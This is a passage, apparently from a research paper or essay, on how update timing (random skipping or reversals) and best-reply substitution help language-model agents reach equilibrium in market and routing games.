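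Independent skipping is the easiest measure for separate firms to adopt because it needs no coordinator. Each team only has to hold some improvements, chosen at random, for a later release. A firm may be reluctant to do this while its competitors deploy immediately, but a platform could decide at random whether to deploy each update a team submits or hold it for later.

The market, routing and shared-resource experiments described above don't compare these measures, because all agents act at the same time in every round. Some test related interventions, such as Mori and Johnson's random reversals. Unlike skipping, these reversals keep changing agents' actions after the agents have reached an equilibrium. If each of three agents reverses its decision 15 per cent of the time, at least one does so in 39 per cent of rounds.

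Deshpande and Jacobson changed the agents' replies instead of the timing of their updates. In their market of five firms, they replaced GPT-4 with a program that always gave best replies. Prices moved towards equilibrium when they replaced it in the largest firm, and almost reached equilibrium when they replaced it in the two largest, which held 60 per cent of the market. A regulator or platform would have to impose the program, since the firms earn more without it.

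The routing game would be convenient for testing the effect of update timing. With 13 agents on one route and 5 on the other, agents making best replies one at a time would reach an even split after four switches. If all 13 could move at once but each skipped its update with a probability of 9/13, about 69 per cent, the chance of an even split in the next round would be 23 per cent. If GPT-4o agents still crowded onto one route when only one could switch at a time, the problem would be their replies, and changing the schedule would not be enough to fix it.
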